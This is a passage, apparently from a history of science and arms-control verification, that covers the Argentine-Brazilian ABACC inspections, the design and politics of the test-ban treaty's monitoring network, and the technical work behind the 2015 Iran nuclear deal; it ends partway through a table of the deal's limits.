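Meanwhile, the working group became a permanent committee of diplomats and officials from the two nuclear energy commissions. They drafted common rules for material accountancy. At first they expected each commission to inspect the other country's plants directly. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards specialist who took part, recalled that the drafters were surprised when the presidents asked for a separate organisation. The presidents wanted one because a discrepancy found by a Brazilian official in an Argentine plant could become a quarrel between the two governments, whereas a joint agency could investigate it first.

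In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico, that bans all nuclear explosive devices, including any for civil engineering, because these are technically indistinguishable from weapons. It also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). On 13 December, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that brought all the two countries' nuclear material under international safeguards as well. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

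### How cross-inspection works

ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, a budget of about $5 million a year that the two governments fund equally, and no laboratories of its own. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, explains that most ABACC inspectors have ordinary jobs in the two national nuclear programmes. Their commissions nominate them, and they work for ABACC only during a mission. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants. Laboratories in one country may analyse samples from the other.

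In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections and made 70 visits to check plant designs. It was responsible for 77 sites, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil. The work took 889 inspector-days, about a year's work for four people.

The main advantage is the inspectors' technical knowledge. An engineer who works with reactor fuel all year will probably notice an odd reading or an implausible excuse sooner than a generalist would. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director, told Dunlap that the agency's inspectors know the technical details of any plant they visit, unlike some of the IAEA's. She probably overstates their knowledge, because the two countries chose different technologies. Argentina built reactors that run on natural uranium while Brazil chose enriched fuel, and Argentina enriched uranium by diffusion while Brazil used centrifuges. An Argentine inspector may therefore never have worked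 with the centrifuges at Brazil's most sensitive plants.

When Argentina and Brazil first drew closer, some American and European observers feared that they might build a bomb together. Two governments that inspect each other could agree to overlook each other's violations, so outsiders needed the IAEA to inspect alongside ABACC and draw its own conclusions. Marzo recalled that the IAEA's inspectors at first doubted whether ABACC could do technical work at all, and that it took three years to convince them.

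A friendly neighbour might also keep quiet about a problem without conspiring to hide it. Argentina knew about the Cachimbo shafts while Brazil was still denying their purpose. Brazil privately described them as stores for nuclear waste, and Argentina chose not to let the matter disrupt the rapprochement. That patience turned out well, but it is a poor model for an inspector. Each country also expects the other's inspectors soon, which may discourage both from pressing a small discrepancy.

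### The screens at Resende

Every inspection also exposes technology to someone who might copy it. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared ABACC to cotton wool between two crystals, a soft layer that lets Brazil and the IAEA touch without damaging each other. The four-party arrangement included special inspection rules that kept Brazil's enrichment technology partly hidden.

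Those rules caused a dispute in 2004, when Brazil was preparing an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, citing the risk of industrial espionage. The IAEA objected. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium entering and leaving the plant, but they would have more trouble ruling out that the operator was also enriching undeclared uranium. For that, they needed to know how many centrifuges there were and how well they worked. They also needed to see the pipes, since an operator who reconnects the centrifuges can enrich uranium further than declared.

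In late 2004 the two sides agreed on a compromise that gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves but still hid the centrifuges. The compromise was reasonable because the pipes reveal more about misuse, while the rotors contain most of the commercial secrets.

Brazil's stated motive is plausible, because few countries can build such machines and none of them shares the design. Yet Freire Junior and colleagues write that the centrifuge blueprint and some fast-acting valves came from undisclosed sources, so Brazil may also have wanted to hide the origin of its technology. Brazilian politicians added to the suspicion. Spektor notes that a science minister lost his post after saying that Brazil should acquire the know-how for a bomb.

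Argentine inspectors were enough to reassure Argentina, but the IAEA had to satisfy governments outside the bilateral arrangement, so ABACC's assurances about Brazil could not settle the matter.

### Was there an arms race to stop?

In a September 1982 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned that if Argentina or Brazil built a nuclear device, the other might try to acquire weapons "as quickly as possible" (quoted in AS/COA's *The Long View*, 2015). If that danger was real, which several scholars now doubt, ABACC helped to end a nuclear rivalry.

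Spektor found no sign in newly opened archives that leaders on either side feared the other was about to build a bomb. Argentina told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu before announcing it to the world, and Brazil gave Argentina similar advance notice in 1987. By 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) likewise concludes that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear rivalry.

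These two findings are not independent, because Spektor ran the workshop with Nicholas Wheeler of Birmingham. Over three days, they questioned retired officials from both countries together about the documents. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, which introduces the record of those conversations, describes the same events more dramatically, saying that Sarney and Alfonsín averted "a competitive spiral" by deciding to trust each other. Officials who negotiated an agreement may also remember their own country's intentions as more innocent than they were. Still, letters written at the time support the view that neither side was very afraid. The shafts at Cachimbo show only that part of Brazil's military wanted to keep the option of a test.

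On this reading, Argentina and Brazil were already fairly sure of each other, and ABACC's inspections served mainly to prove their intentions to foreign suppliers and lenders who still had doubts. If so, ABACC is weaker evidence that mutual inspection can work between states that fear each other.

### Why the two governments agreed

The cooperation began under military rule, so democracy, the most common explanation, cannot have started it. Generals settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, and Brazil's last military government suggested renouncing nuclear explosives in 1983. But elected civilians opened the enrichment plants and accepted inspections. Alfonsín and Sarney both used nuclear diplomacy to assert control over their armed forces, and Collor was freer to overrule the military than Sarney.

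Economic crisis helps explain why inspections came in 1991. Both countries had very high inflation and could hardly afford their nuclear programmes. Menem and Collor wanted foreign investment, and American trade restrictions had led some Brazilian companies to favour international inspection.

The nuclear agencies had their own reasons to accept inspection by a neighbour. It offered them foreign approval without immediate membership of the NPT and let them keep their enrichment plants. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg et al., 2018) adds that both countries insisted on the right to nuclear propulsion for ships. Spektor calls the partnership a shield against outside pressure. The terms suit the agencies so well that their interests probably shaped the agreement more than the physicists' appeals did.

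Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012, makes the strongest case for expert influence. She argues that the scientists and officials on the joint committee formed an epistemic community. They met every 120 days, designed the inspection system and had access to the presidents who adopted it. Her claim about the design is convincing, because the accounting rules were ready when Menem and Collor decided to act, and ABACC came into being about a year later. It is harder to show that the committee changed what the presidents wanted, since they had appointed it to pursue a policy they already favoured.

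Most of these experts worked for the state. The academic physicists had no formal role in the resulting system, and ABACC's governing commission consists of two officials from each country, one from the foreign ministry and one from the nuclear authority. The physicists' call for parliamentary control was met in Brazil, where the constitution of October 1988 limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and requires the approval of Congress. But one physicist, José Goldemberg, who had chaired the founding meeting of the Brazilian Physics Society, was Collor's science secretary when the government closed the Cachimbo shafts in 1990.

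### ABACC's standing

ABACC had carried out 3,000 inspections by 2018. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the Additional Protocol, which both countries had resisted. Some Argentine officials worried that the protocol would make ABACC redundant and that they would lose their only way to see into Brazil's programme.

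Brazil's planned nuclear submarine will test the inspection system because it will run on enriched uranium, which inspectors cannot count while the vessel is on patrol. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for such fuel but leaves the parties to negotiate the details. Marcelo Böhlke, who has studied the problem for Brazil's foreign ministry, expects legal and political difficulties. The navy will want to keep the reactor's design and the submarine's movements secret, while the IAEA will need to know that the uranium is still in the reactor.

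## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly voted 158 to 3, with five abstentions, to adopt the complete test ban that governments had failed to agree on in 1963. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War had spent twenty years designing most of the monitoring system, usually with no prospect of a treaty. Other scientists had advised President Clinton on whether the United States could keep its weapons working without testing them. The monitoring system is now largely built, but the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999, has still not taken effect.

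### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973, seismologists met diplomats in Geneva for one of the occasional expert meetings on test-ban monitoring. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, now the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

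The conference asked the group to specify an international system for exchanging seismic data, including the stations, communication links and data-processing centres. The group had no power to negotiate. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, attended at least one of its first four sessions, though the Soviet Union stayed away from the first. Chinese experts joined in the 1980s.

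The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held their own talks on a complete ban in the late 1970s, but these lapsed, and full negotiations did not begin until 1994. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive in the meantime. It also calls the group the only multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which is wrong, since the conference that hosted the group was also negotiating a ban on chemical weapons throughout the 1980s.

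The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations and two levels of data. Every station would routinely send a few numbers for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Stations would send the full recording, or waveform, only on request. This suited the telex lines of the time and also the Soviet Union, which wanted to proceed gradually.

### Three trials

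The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. The participants mostly recorded earthquakes, so they could practise without any nuclear explosions.

| Trial | Participants | Data exchanged | Main weakness exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, three data centres | Basic readings | Countries needed better equipment and common standards |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, four data centres | Readings and waveforms | The data centres often disagreed |
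| 1995 to 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end, one data centre | Continuous waveforms from the primary stations | Analysts needed better methods for characterising events |

Soviet policy changed between the first two trials. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador proposed regular exchanges of waveforms, which his government had resisted. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, attribute the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. They write as insiders. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, and all three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that the Pentagon's research agency had largely funded.

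Instruments were improving too. In 1985 NORSAR opened an array of 25 seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A computer shifts their recordings so that waves from a chosen direction line up, then adds them together. If the background vibrations at the sites are unrelated, the signal grows 25 times but the background only five times, making the signal five times stronger relative to the background. In December 1988 the array clearly recorded a Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons from about 4,000 km away.

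The 1991 trial showed that good instruments were not enough. Data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area analysed the same data for 42 days. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), all four centres found only about 40% of the events in the final lists. Analysts could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event. The final lists were due within seven days but were usually a day or two late, and sometimes more than two weeks late. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the lists included many European quarry blasts, while coverage of Africa and South America was thin.

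The group concluded that the system should have a single data centre. It also admitted that it had not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although this was "of crucial importance" to governments. Postponing that question, which had bitterly divided the delegations in 1959, probably made it easier for rivals to work together.

For the third trial, the United States paid for a data centre in Arlington, Virginia, which had about 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The centre needed new software to work out which signals belonged together. Traditional programs started from an estimated location for an event and then searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. Ringdal and Tormod Kværna had developed a method that covers the area with a grid, which the Arlington centre extended to 2,562 points around the globe. For each point, a computer calculates when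 waves from there would reach each station, and it registers an event when enough signals arrive at the right times. By early 2000 the centre had listed 99,212 events, more than fifty a day.

### From the trials to the treaty

Much of this work went straight into the treaty. The negotiators chose most of the 50 primary seismic stations from those in the third trial, and they based the auxiliary network on a list that the group had drawn up. They also adopted the single data centre. The United States later gave its software to the new centre in Vienna. The treaty's International Monitoring System consists of:

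- 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously
- 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which supply data on request to help locate an event
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which record sound waves in the oceans
- 60 infrasound stations, which record very low-frequency sound in the air
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and, at some sites, radioactive gases

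Sixteen laboratories analyse samples from the radionuclide stations, which brings the total to 337 facilities. Ringdal and colleagues report that 303 of them had been certified by late 2021. The negotiators also considered a special satellite system but found it far too expensive.

Politics affected even the choice of stations. China wanted an additional hydroacoustic station north of Norway, and Russia refused. Ringdal and Svein Mykkeltveit helped to resolve the dispute by suggesting a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen. Such a station can also detect waves that have travelled through the ocean. India, which opposed the final text, had its four stations removed from the treaty's list.

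Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concludes that scientists can prepare a verification system before governments commit themselves to negotiating. The transfer of stations and software is strong evidence for this. But the trials do not show that the negotiators needed twenty years of preparation. Governments had little shared experience with the other three types of station, yet their experts agreed on those networks within about two years. The long preparation probably mattered most for underground tests, which had caused the worst disputes.

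The will to negotiate came with the end of the Cold War and the testing moratoriums that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain adopted between 1990 and 1992, not from the experts. The hardest dispute in the talks was about which states had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and better seismology could not have settled it. Experts from China, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States attended the group's session in August 1991, but none of these countries has ratified the treaty.

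### Why governments judge violations themselves

The data centre in Vienna sends member states lists of events but does not accuse anyone of testing. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, says on its page *International Data Centre* that the first automatic list goes out within an hour of an event and fuller ones follow after four and six hours. The centre also produces "screened" lists, which leave out events that are clearly natural by agreed criteria.

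The negotiating governments insisted early on that they would judge for themselves whether a state had violated the treaty. A finding of violation could lead to sanctions, and no major power wanted an international staff to make it. Governments also have satellite images and other intelligence that the staff do not see. This arrangement may help the centre keep the trust of rival states, because its analysts never have to accuse one of them of cheating. However, Ringdal and colleagues point out that many developing countries lack the specialists to interpret the data, so they may have to rely on the judgment of others.

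Once the treaty is in force, a member can request an on-site inspection over "any matter which may cause concern about possible non-compliance". At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve the inspection. Inspectors can then search up to 1,000 square kilometres and may eventually drill for radioactive material.

That limit makes accurate location important. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 km. When NORSAR first tried to locate events with a small array, its results typically differed by 30 km from those of the whole Nordic network, which had large errors of its own. A global network is more accurate, but seismic waves travel at different speeds through different kinds of rock, so seismologists had to calibrate it region by region. NORSAR organised five annual workshops on the problem from 1999.

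### What are small tests good for?

The nuclear powers at first wanted the treaty to permit very small tests. The American position allowed explosions of up to about 2 kg of TNT equivalent, while some Pentagon officials wanted a limit of about 500 tons. In 1995 the government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on classified problems, to study the question. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study. The 14 people who wrote it included experienced weapon designers from Los Alamos and Livermore, so opponents could not dismiss it as the work of outsiders.

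The argument depended on "boosting". In a modern weapon, a small fission explosion in the first stage, called the primary, heats a mixture of hydrogen isotopes until they fuse. The fusion releases neutrons that split much more of the plutonium. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to set off the main stage. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) assessed what the United States could learn from tests at each yield.

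| Yield | What a test could show | Value for the American arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 kg | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion | Little, because designers have to alter the weapon drastically for the test |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting | Limited, and the results could mislead |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Some, if testing continues indefinitely |
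| More than 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a serious defect works | Potentially essential, but the authors did not expect to need it |

The case for 500-ton tests was the strongest. Weapons age, and engineers may have to remake parts by new methods. A test of the rebuilt primary could then increase confidence that it still works. But a few years of testing in the 1990s would provide no information about parts made decades later. The tests would have to continue, which would be "tantamount to remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".

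Drell and colleagues thought other measures deserved priority. The laboratories could inspect weapons for signs of ageing and remake parts as closely as possible to the originals. They could also widen the margin between the yield a primary needs and the lowest yield it is likely to produce, for example by replacing the boost gas more often. The group was highly confident in the existing weapons because of more than 1,000 past tests. It thought the problems that had once required nuclear tests came mainly from incomplete design work, and did not expect them to recur.

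These conclusions depended on the assumption that the United States would not develop new designs. They also concerned a country that had conducted an unusually large number of tests, so they do not show how much a less experienced country could learn from a small explosion.

The study was delivered on 3 August 1995, and on 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" treaty. The timing suggests that the study contributed to his decision, and its findings gave him a technical answer to the Pentagon. There were other influences too. France, under heavy criticism for resuming tests in the Pacific, had endorsed a zero-yield ban the day before. Clinton also had assurances from the directors of the weapons laboratories, and he promised them a well-funded programme of research without nuclear explosions, known as stockpile stewardship. He said that if the government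 ever lost confidence in an essential weapon, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing. Kennedy had won over the military in 1963 with similar promises.

The other nuclear powers eventually accepted zero yield too. The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion" but does not define the term. American officials say the ban rules out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but permits "subcritical" experiments, in which high explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

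### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, for two years refused to hold hearings on it. Democrats pressed for action, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks. By then Senator Jon Kyl had quietly gathered more than the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty, while the administration had barely begun to campaign for it.

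The directors of the three weapons laboratories all testified on 7 October that the existing weapons were safe and reliable. John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore expected stockpile stewardship to work if Congress funded it steadily, but they could not guarantee it, because some of the main computers and experimental machines would not be ready for years. Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had led the American delegation at the testing talks of 1988 to 1990, was more critical. He said the United States would face an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested just below the level of detection.

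The directors' caution hurt the treaty because supporters needed 67 votes and had to persuade doubtful Republicans, who could now quote the government's own experts. The directors had said much the same in 1995, but Clinton had accepted it then as sufficient assurance. Scientists could not promise that an untried programme would succeed for decades, and the two sides disagreed about who should bear the burden of that uncertainty.

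The experts also argued about monitoring. Days before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests reliably enough to ensure compliance. The main American societies of geophysicists and seismologists replied that the monitoring network, once completed, could work with other instruments to reliably detect explosions of one kiloton or more. The two statements are compatible because they concern tests of different sizes.

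Officials had also raised a false alarm in August 1997, when they suspected Russia of a nuclear test after a small seismic event, of about magnitude 3.5, near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists soon placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and considered it an earthquake. The government took until November to accept that it had not been a nuclear test. Supporters of the treaty could argue that the instruments had located the event correctly, but the months of confusion also gave opponents an argument.

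Many senators would have opposed the treaty even if the monitoring instruments had been perfect. They doubted that an American promise would restrain North Korea or Iran, objected to a treaty of unlimited duration and did not trust the executive council to approve inspections. Relations between Clinton and the Republicans were very bad after his impeachment trial that winter. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans blocked this. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans supporting it. Kyl had enough votes to defeat the treaty before the laboratory directors spoke, so their testimony probably affected the size of the defeat more than the outcome.

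### The National Academies' reports

After the vote, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to look for a way to proceed. In January 2001, Shalikashvili recommended ratifying the treaty and reviewing it every ten years. The government also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical objections. A committee under the physicist John Holdren reported in 2002, and another under the physicist Ellen Williams updated its work in 2012.

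Both committees concluded that the United States could keep its arsenal safe and reliable without tests if it provided enough money and skilled staff. By 2012 there was more evidence for this. The laboratories had refurbished several types of weapon, and studies published in 2006 indicated that the plutonium in most primaries would last at least a century, about twice the earlier minimum estimates. The Williams committee still warned that the programme depended on steady support and keeping experienced people.

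The Holdren committee estimated that the finished monitoring network could detect and identify explosions of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa if nobody tried to hide them. A country that muffled a test in a large cavity could not confidently hide more than one or two kilotons. The Williams committee lowered that figure to less than one kiloton in the same regions for a country that wanted to keep the risk of detection to 10%. It attributed this partly to stations closer to possible test sites. Only nearby stations can record high-frequency waves well, and cavities weaken these waves less than low-frequency ones, as small explosions in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed.

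Both committees then asked what a country could gain by cheating. Russia and China already had modern weapons and might learn something from small secret tests, but the committees doubted that this would change the military balance. A country new to nuclear weapons would need tests of several kilotons to develop a hydrogen bomb with confidence, and the network would probably detect those. The Holdren committee judged that the worst likely cheating under a treaty would threaten the United States less than open testing by all countries without one.

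The reports are somewhat weaker as independent evidence because the physicist Richard Garwin helped write both of them and the JASON study, and several other members had long supported a ban. But the Williams committee included Tarter, the former Livermore director, and a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Critics mostly make the political argument that the United States should not accept even a small risk of undetected tests while relying on untested repairs to its own weapons. They have not shown that the committee's estimates were badly wrong. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

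### How the network performed

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all six, and each time the data centre located the explosion and sent its results to member states within hours. The yields were much less certain. The table shows the yields estimated from the centre's magnitudes with the formulas for Kazakhstan and Nevada from the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

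| Date of test | Magnitude | Yield if the rock were like Kazakhstan's | Yield if the rock were like Nevada's |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | 1.7 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | 5 kt |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | 16 kt |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt | 12 kt |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | 29 kt |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | 490 kt |

Most published estimates fall between the two columns. Nobody outside North Korea knows the true yields, because the country has never allowed a calibration like the one American and Soviet scientists carried out in 1988.

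The first explosion was the most demanding test of the network. It was probably smaller than one kiloton, and little more than half of the network existed. Even so, 22 of its seismic stations recorded the signal, and two weeks later a station in Yellowknife, Canada, found traces of radioactive xenon that probably came from the explosion. Critics in 1999 had doubted that the network could perform so well.

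The radionuclide stations were less consistent. They found nothing after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station detected xenon from the 2013 test only 55 days later. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves, so only radioactive material proves that an explosion was nuclear. A well-sealed test may release too little of it to detect.

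Ringdal and colleagues conclude that detection of the North Korean tests and the 1998 Indian and Pakistani tests confirmed "the adequacy of the verification provisions". This goes too far, because North Korea announced its tests and always used the same site, so analysts knew where to look and what to expect. In addition, seismologists found no signal from either of the two explosions of less than a kiloton that India announced on 13 May 1998. The yields may have been smaller than India said, or loose sand may have absorbed the waves.

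NORSAR's own archive provides another example. In 1992 a Russian newspaper revealed that Soviet scientists had set off a nuclear device of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. No seismic agency had reported it. When NORSAR's staff searched their old records, they found that their computer had detected the explosion but placed it almost 500 km away, and that an analyst had then left the weak signal out of the published list. Ringdal and colleagues are probably right that today's denser network would catch such an explosion, but the case shows that monitoring also depends on someone recognising what a recorded signal is.

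### Accusations of very small tests

The current accusations concern tests far smaller than most of North Korea's. In May 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. A year later the State Department raised similar concerns about China, citing heavy activity at its Lop Nor test site and the use of containment chambers for explosions. The department published no measurements of a nuclear explosion in either country.

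In February 2026 American officials accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using a cavity to hide it. They cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 km from the Lop Nor test site. China denied the charge. The test-ban organisation replied that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said both were far below the yield of about 500 tons that its network can reliably detect, and that the data alone could not establish their cause.

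On the Kazakhstan formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds very roughly to an explosion of only about five tons in hard rock, which could be an ordinary mine blast. If a cavity weakened the signal seventyfold, as one did in Mississippi in 1966, the explosion could have been several hundred tons or more. A small earthquake could also produce such a signal. The record is therefore compatible with the American accusation but does not confirm it, so the United States would need other intelligence to prove its case.

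Scientists have disagreed before about whether a similar event was a nuclear test. In 2015 two seismologists concluded that a tiny signal from North Korea, recorded on 12 May 2010, came from a nuclear test of about three tons. Radioactive traces found in the region that month seemed to support this interpretation. Another team examined more recordings and concluded in 2017 that the event was probably an earthquake.

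Analysts can also estimate how large an explosion could have gone undetected. NORSAR developed a method that does this continuously for a chosen site, using the background vibrations at each station. For Novaya Zemlya, it lowers the limit by about one unit of magnitude compared with standard processing. But the method can only set an upper limit, and experiments equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT fall far below it. Nobody can therefore use the network's data to confirm IPPNW's statement in September 2026 that all the treaty's signatories are complying with it.

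How much these tests matter depends partly on whether explosions too small to start boosting are useful, a question JASON examined in 1995. If they are of little use, a country that refrains from them loses little. Robinson and others thought Russia could gain more from them, particularly for new designs. The published evidence does not settle the disagreement because the details of what such tests reveal are secret.

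Inspectors at the test sites could detect some things that distant stations cannot. Drell and colleagues noted in 1995 that visitors could measure the neutrons from a small experiment without learning how a weapon works. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that runs the weapons laboratories, offered to work with other countries on letting observers monitor subcritical experiments. Russia and China did not take up the offer.

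Governments have since moved in the opposite direction. When Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin presented the move as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. Eight of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires had not ratified by 2021, and Russia's withdrawal raised the number to nine. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

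Repairs to a station gave the hydroacoustic network full coverage for the first time, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. Tonga's ratification completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific region, The Brussels Times reported in August 2026. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an on-site inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Kommersant that he was troubled when states allowed for a return to testing. CTBTO inspectors cannot visit the test sites at Lop Nor or Novaya Zemlya until the treaty takes effect.

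## The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was based on an American requirement that Iran need at least a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Nuclear scientists worked out which combinations of machines and material would meet this requirement. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, but the United States left in 2018 and the deal later collapsed.

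### A year's warning

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) traces the negotiations back to 2003, when the IAEA reported on secret nuclear facilities at Natanz. By early 2015 Iran had about 18,000 first-generation centrifuges, half of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, told senators that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in two to three months (*Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz's Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, 2015).

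In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, explained why a longer breakout time is useful. The breakout time has to cover both the time inspectors need to detect a violation and the time governments need to respond. If Iran enriched uranium openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks. If it hid the work, laboratories would need at least two months to analyse environmental samples and another month to confirm the result. A breakout time of a year would then leave about nine months for a response, while one of three months would leave none. The one-year target was a political judgment, since no calculation shows that governments need nine months rather than six or twelve.

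Different combinations of limits could meet the one-year breakout target. Iran could have more centrifuges if it kept less enriched uranium, or the reverse. An American official said in March 2015 that a concession in one place had to be "offset someplace else" (Iran Watch, *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)*, 2015). The diplomats could therefore bargain over individual limits while scientists checked that each package still met the target.

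### Moniz and Salehi

In early 2015 the talks were stuck on technical questions, mainly about Natanz. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described what happened next in an interview that August, translated by the research institute MEMRI. His colleagues pressed him to join the talks. He agreed on condition that his American counterpart came too, because he thought an Iranian vice-president should not negotiate with another country's experts. The Americans accepted within a day, and in late February President Obama asked Moniz, a nuclear physicist, to join.

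The World's *Of course two MIT alums got the ball rolling to the Iran nuclear deal* (2015) emphasized Moniz and Salehi's shared past at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Moniz taught there while Salehi was a doctoral student, but Salehi never took one of his classes.

Salehi recalled that at an early meeting an American expert rejected the assumptions behind his calculations but refused to reveal the Americans' own. Salehi then asked Moniz to name one place in the world that enriched uranium the way the Americans proposed. Moniz ended the meeting, and the two men talked alone for two or three hours. They set aside the opening proposals and eventually settled on about 6,000 centrifuges.

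Salehi had an interest in presenting himself as the man who broke the deadlock, and MEMRI notes that Iranian officials seemed to be competing for credit. But American officials confirmed that it was no accident that Moniz joined when Salehi did. They were more cautious about Moniz's powers, saying that John Kerry, the secretary of state, led the negotiations and that nothing was final until the whole package was.

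Moniz and Salehi both understood the physics and could also speak for their governments, which was a rare combination. James Fisk had lacked that authority at Geneva in 1958, whereas Moniz could consult Obama during a session. Salehi thought such authority mattered more than expertise, because experts "are constantly challenging each other and never manage to make a final decision".

### What the laboratories checked

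Nine American laboratories and weapons plants supported the negotiators. NDTV's *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a secret replica of Iran's enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The replica included centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and scientists used it to estimate how fast Iran's machines could work.

Negotiators often sent the laboratories questions at short notice. In late 2014 they asked the Livermore laboratory whether a design for Natanz with more than 6,000 running centrifuges would still keep Iran a year from having enough uranium for a bomb. Livermore's team concluded that it would. The laboratories also checked one another's answers, and scientists at Los Alamos were happy to find mistakes in other laboratories' work.

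The scientists also helped to find face-saving solutions. Iran refused to close Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Over dinner in Vienna in the summer of 2014, American experts began to discuss what a peaceful laboratory could do there. One idea was to use some of the centrifuges to purify medical isotopes. In March 2015, scientists at Oak Ridge spent a Friday night and Saturday checking whether this was feasible and whether Iran could easily switch the machines back to uranium. Their assessment was favourable, though Heinonen warned that centrifuges used to purify xenon would be fairly easy to convert back, while zinc or molybdenum would contaminate them.

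The six governments negotiating with Iran each used their own model of breakout time and kept it secret. An unnamed American official said that all six, including Russia, got "remarkably similar results", but the public had only that official's word for this. In 1959, by contrast, American and Soviet scientists had disagreed along national lines about earthquakes. Enrichment is easier to calculate, and the IAEA had years of data on Iran's machines. American laboratory staff outside the talks and independent experts with security clearances had reviewed some of the proposals.

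### The main limits

The limits below come from *Annex I*, the nuclear part of the deal, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Most began in January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | No more than 5,060, all of the oldest type (IR-1) and all at Natanz | 10 years |
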